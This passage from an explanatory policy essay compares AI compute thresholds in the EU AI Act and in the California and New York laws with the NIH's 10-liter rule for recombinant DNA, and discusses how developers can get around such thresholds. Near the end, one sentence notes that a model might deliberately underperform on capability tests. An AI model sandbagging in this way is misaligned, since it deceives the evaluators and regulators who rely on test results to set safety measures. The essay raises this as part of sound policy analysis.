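Officials explained the 10²³ FLOP figure in more detail than the others. An introductory passage of the AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and 10²³ was a round number near the low end. The calculation shows the compute typically needed to train such a model and was never meant to show when a model becomes dangerous.

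The Commission's working paper had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of its original examples came from universities and research nonprofits, and it decided that models built only for research were a poor guide to what the law should cover.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only a starting point for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets both the compute and output conditions, since it produces text, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one task. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute also fails the output condition. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

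Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold.

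The Commission chose a relative limit because the same additional training takes more compute on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider could not foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on all the systemic-risk duties. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach the limit, but expected the number to grow.

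### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, uses the same threshold as Biden's order. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

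All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These larger developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

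According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law is selective because legislators wanted to learn about serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law. Like the EU, California aimed to pick out the leading models, but the findings do not explain why the threshold should be exactly 10²⁶.

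The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed the state attorney general's proposed power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them, so California's figure is harder to change than the EU's.

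New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version drops the cost test and follows California, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for all frontier developers and additional duties for large ones. As computing becomes cheaper, more models pass a fixed number of operations, and the cost test would have excluded more of them.

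Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and has broad authority to write more detailed rules.

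## Where the parallel holds and where it fails

Writers on AI often look back to Asilomar. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a 67-page study by Katja Grace on whether the conference actually averted a danger and what it could teach people working on AI. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the lesson that oversight need not stop innovation. RAND, a US research organization, compared AI with four technologies, including genetic engineering. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of the 10-liter rule with compute thresholds, so any argument from one to the other has to be pieced together from two separate literatures.

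A supporter of compute thresholds could describe the 10-liter rule as a crude limit that held back a few worrying experiments while scientists learned more. A critic could describe it as a round number that probably reflected the centrifuges of 1975 and is still in the Guidelines half a century later. Both descriptions are fair. Which one fits AI depends on whether compute tracks risk as volume did, how easily developers can get around a threshold, what happens to those who exceed it, and whether officials can revise it in time.

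### Volume and compute measure different things

Growing a larger culture increases the number of organisms that could escape without changing the organisms themselves, whereas more training compute changes the model itself. In Heim and Koessler's account, more compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities make more harm possible. Researchers have measured the relationship between compute and loss well enough to write formulas for it, called scaling laws. The later steps are less predictable, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly and the harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself.

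In one way, this makes compute the better proxy. A regulator can infer something about a model from its compute, whereas an inspector could infer nothing about the host from the volume of the tank, and in the earlier cell-count example the host mattered far more than the volume. But compute is less dependable, because doubling it has no fixed effect on how dangerous a model is, while doubling the volume of a given culture doubles the number of cells.

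The 1976 rule also had an advantage that general compute thresholds lack. It applied only to DNA known to make harmful products, so somebody had already judged the organism before volume was considered. The closest equivalent in AI law was the lower threshold that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But compute may be a poor guide to what these models can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts their capabilities. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by adding enough other data that biological sequences were no longer the majority.

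Crook and Pannu (2026) focus on training data rather than compute, because the type of data is closely tied to a biological model's dangerous abilities. They report that more than 100 researchers at a conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary endorsed controls on such data. These controls resemble the NIH's treatment of toxin genes, which depended on what was in the organism and applied at any volume.

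The number of running copies of a model, or the number of people using it, is a closer match to volume. The copies are identical, so a fault that causes harm once in a million conversations will cause harm about a thousand times in a billion. The EU already takes some account of this in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, but nobody knows those numbers before a model's release.

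User numbers are also a poor guide to the consequences of theft. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, however few were running before. Volume had the same weakness as a proxy because escaped bacteria could multiply.

### Getting around the limit

People can know both volume and compute before the work starts. Developers plan compute carefully because large training runs cost millions of dollars. Companies that rent out computing power can also check how much a developer used without seeing its data or model design.

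A laboratory could get around a volume limit by splitting the culture, growing two 6-liter cultures side by side or 9 liters every week, which is 468 liters a year. Splitting still achieves part of the limit's purpose, because one broken vessel then releases at most 6 or 9 liters. Splitting up the development of an AI model has no such benefit, because the result is still a single model with all the capabilities it gained at each stage.

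Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could make a model do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable. Their argument works well for companies that train models from scratch, but less well for those that build on existing ones.

Fine-tuning adds little to a model's training compute, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the original compute would. They would set the threshold lower to allow for this, perhaps by a factor of ten.

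Distillation can reduce training compute even more. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from but took only 3 percent as much compute to train. At that ratio, a developer could distill a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 3 × 10²⁴, well below the main thresholds in California and the EU. DistilBERT is an early and fairly narrow example, and the ratio may be much worse for a large general-purpose model.

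A 2023 proposal, *Compute Thresholds*, would close this gap by counting all the computation in a model's history since September 2021, including that used for any base model and any model that generated training data. But developers would need records from every company whose models they had built on.

Compute used to run a model is harder to fit into a training threshold. A model can work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers so that software can pick the best. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such methods as a way to improve capabilities after training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current thresholds leave them out.

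Even among leading models, a more capable model can take less compute to train. According to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on additional training for a smaller model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which was more capable. The analysts expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so this may have been a brief exception.

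### What happens above the line

The 1976 rule banned work above the line unless the researcher won an exception, whereas the compute thresholds now in law only trigger duties.

*Compute Thresholds* proposes the closest AI counterpart to the 1976 rule. Above a lower limit, government inspectors would watch each training run and could pause it. Above a higher limit, training would be forbidden unless a large majority of an expert board accepted the safety case and the representatives of all participating countries agreed. This exception would be much harder to get than the one the NIH gave Eli Lilly.

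Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute should serve only as a first filter, because it is too imperfect a measure of risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Developers would then test the models above the compute threshold, and the results would help determine which safety measures were needed. Ideally, a regulator would limit the risk itself, as US aviation rules do by requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for such a limit to determine decisions by itself.

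Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should bring lighter duties. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security, as long as a company can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. By this standard, the 1976 rule imposed too heavy a consequence for crossing a crude threshold, although its narrow scope limited the harm. Today's NIH rule is much closer to what they recommend, because crossing 10 liters leads to a local review.

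Even some skeptics accept a modest role for compute thresholds. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls them fine for getting the leading companies to talk to the government about their plans, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs on developers.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

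The first two objections are strong. The third is weaker than it looks, because developers often train small models on far more text, which raises their training compute. Hooker led Cohere's research arm, according to the company's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that builds on the essay. As an AI company, Cohere had an interest in how governments regulated models, but this doesn't make the technical arguments wrong.

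Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. Both sides agree that compute is a crude measure, so much of the dispute is about which errors are acceptable in a filter. A harmless model that crosses the threshold burdens its developer with some extra testing and paperwork, but perhaps nobody will examine a dangerous model that stays below it. Making the duties lighter reduces that burden but not the risk of missing a dangerous model.

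The case for a filter therefore depends on new dangers appearing first in the models with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they probably will, because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold, but California would have to change its law.

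### Which way the number should move

The NIH could keep its threshold because 10 liters of a given organism was about as dangerous in 1990 as in 1976. Better methods might fit more cells into each liter, but only up to a physical limit. The main change was that larger off-the-shelf fermenters made the threshold easier to exceed.

A fixed amount of compute is a less stable measure than a fixed volume because, as algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / rᵗ in t years. With a threefold annual fall, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years.

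Threefold is close to an earlier estimate of 2.83 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites. More recent estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold. Ho's best guess in the February 2026 article for Epoch AI was tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Equivalent of 10²⁶ after one year | After three years |
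|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | Close to the earlier estimate | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

At the tenfold rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²³ after three years, which is the EU's guideline for an ordinary general-purpose model. At half their peak speed, 100 H100 chips could perform that many operations in about 23 days. At the fiftyfold rate, a single H100 running at the same speed would need 19 days. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

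These figures are very uncertain. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because researchers often don't know how much compute companies used. Some of the savings may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If small developers gain less from new methods than large ones do, dangerous abilities may take longer to fall below the thresholds than the table suggests.

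These savings are a reason to lower the thresholds, so that they keep covering models with the same abilities, but the industry's growth is a reason to raise them, so that the number of covered models stays manageable. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. The NIH faced only the pressure to raise its limit.

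Cheaper chips add to the pressure to raise the threshold. Like the off-the-shelf fermenters, they let more people exceed it without changing the danger at that level. The AI Act lists greater hardware efficiency as a reason to amend the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that such efficiency does not affect how risky a given amount of training compute is.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would give extra scrutiny to the models above a certain percentile on an index of several measures. This would help limit the workload, but a model could drop out of the group just because newer ones had overtaken it. That makes sense if the purpose is to study whatever is new, but much less sense if a particular ability is dangerous in itself.

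### Whether the evidence is moving the same way

The NIH relaxed its rule because the evidence about K-12 was reassuring, but the evidence about AI has not followed that pattern. In early 2024, a RAND study compared groups planning a hypothetical biological attack with and without language models and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were, according to Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that by April 2026, participants at an international meeting on AI safety in London were urging governments, in a joint statement, to treat AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat. A joint statement is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the RAND experiment tested models that are now badly out of date.

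Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Biologists could keep studying E. coli K-12, so each year of safe use gave them evidence about the next. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a safe record for one model is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

The GLSP criteria show how much the NIH wanted to know about an organism before it allowed the lightest precautions for large cultures. The NIH may now rely even more on judgments about the organism. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the Guidelines with a broader policy that would use risk-based categories of review, according to the CITI Program (2026).

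Capability tests resemble GLSP in that they examine what a model can do instead of how large its training run was. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, prefers them to compute thresholds for this reason, if the tests are robust. But they are a weaker basis for relaxing a rule. As Heim and Koessler explain, small changes in wording can alter a model's results, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Companies can choose favorable tests. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, a problem biologists did not face when testing whether a weakened strain could survive outside the laboratory.

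Something like GLSP might still work for older AI models. A slightly modified version of a model that many people have used for years without serious harm is a bit like a familiar host with a small, well-understood piece of added DNA. The EU's systemic-risk rules offer a somewhat different exemption, since an older model could leave the class because newer ones had overtaken it, even though it would be no less dangerous than before.
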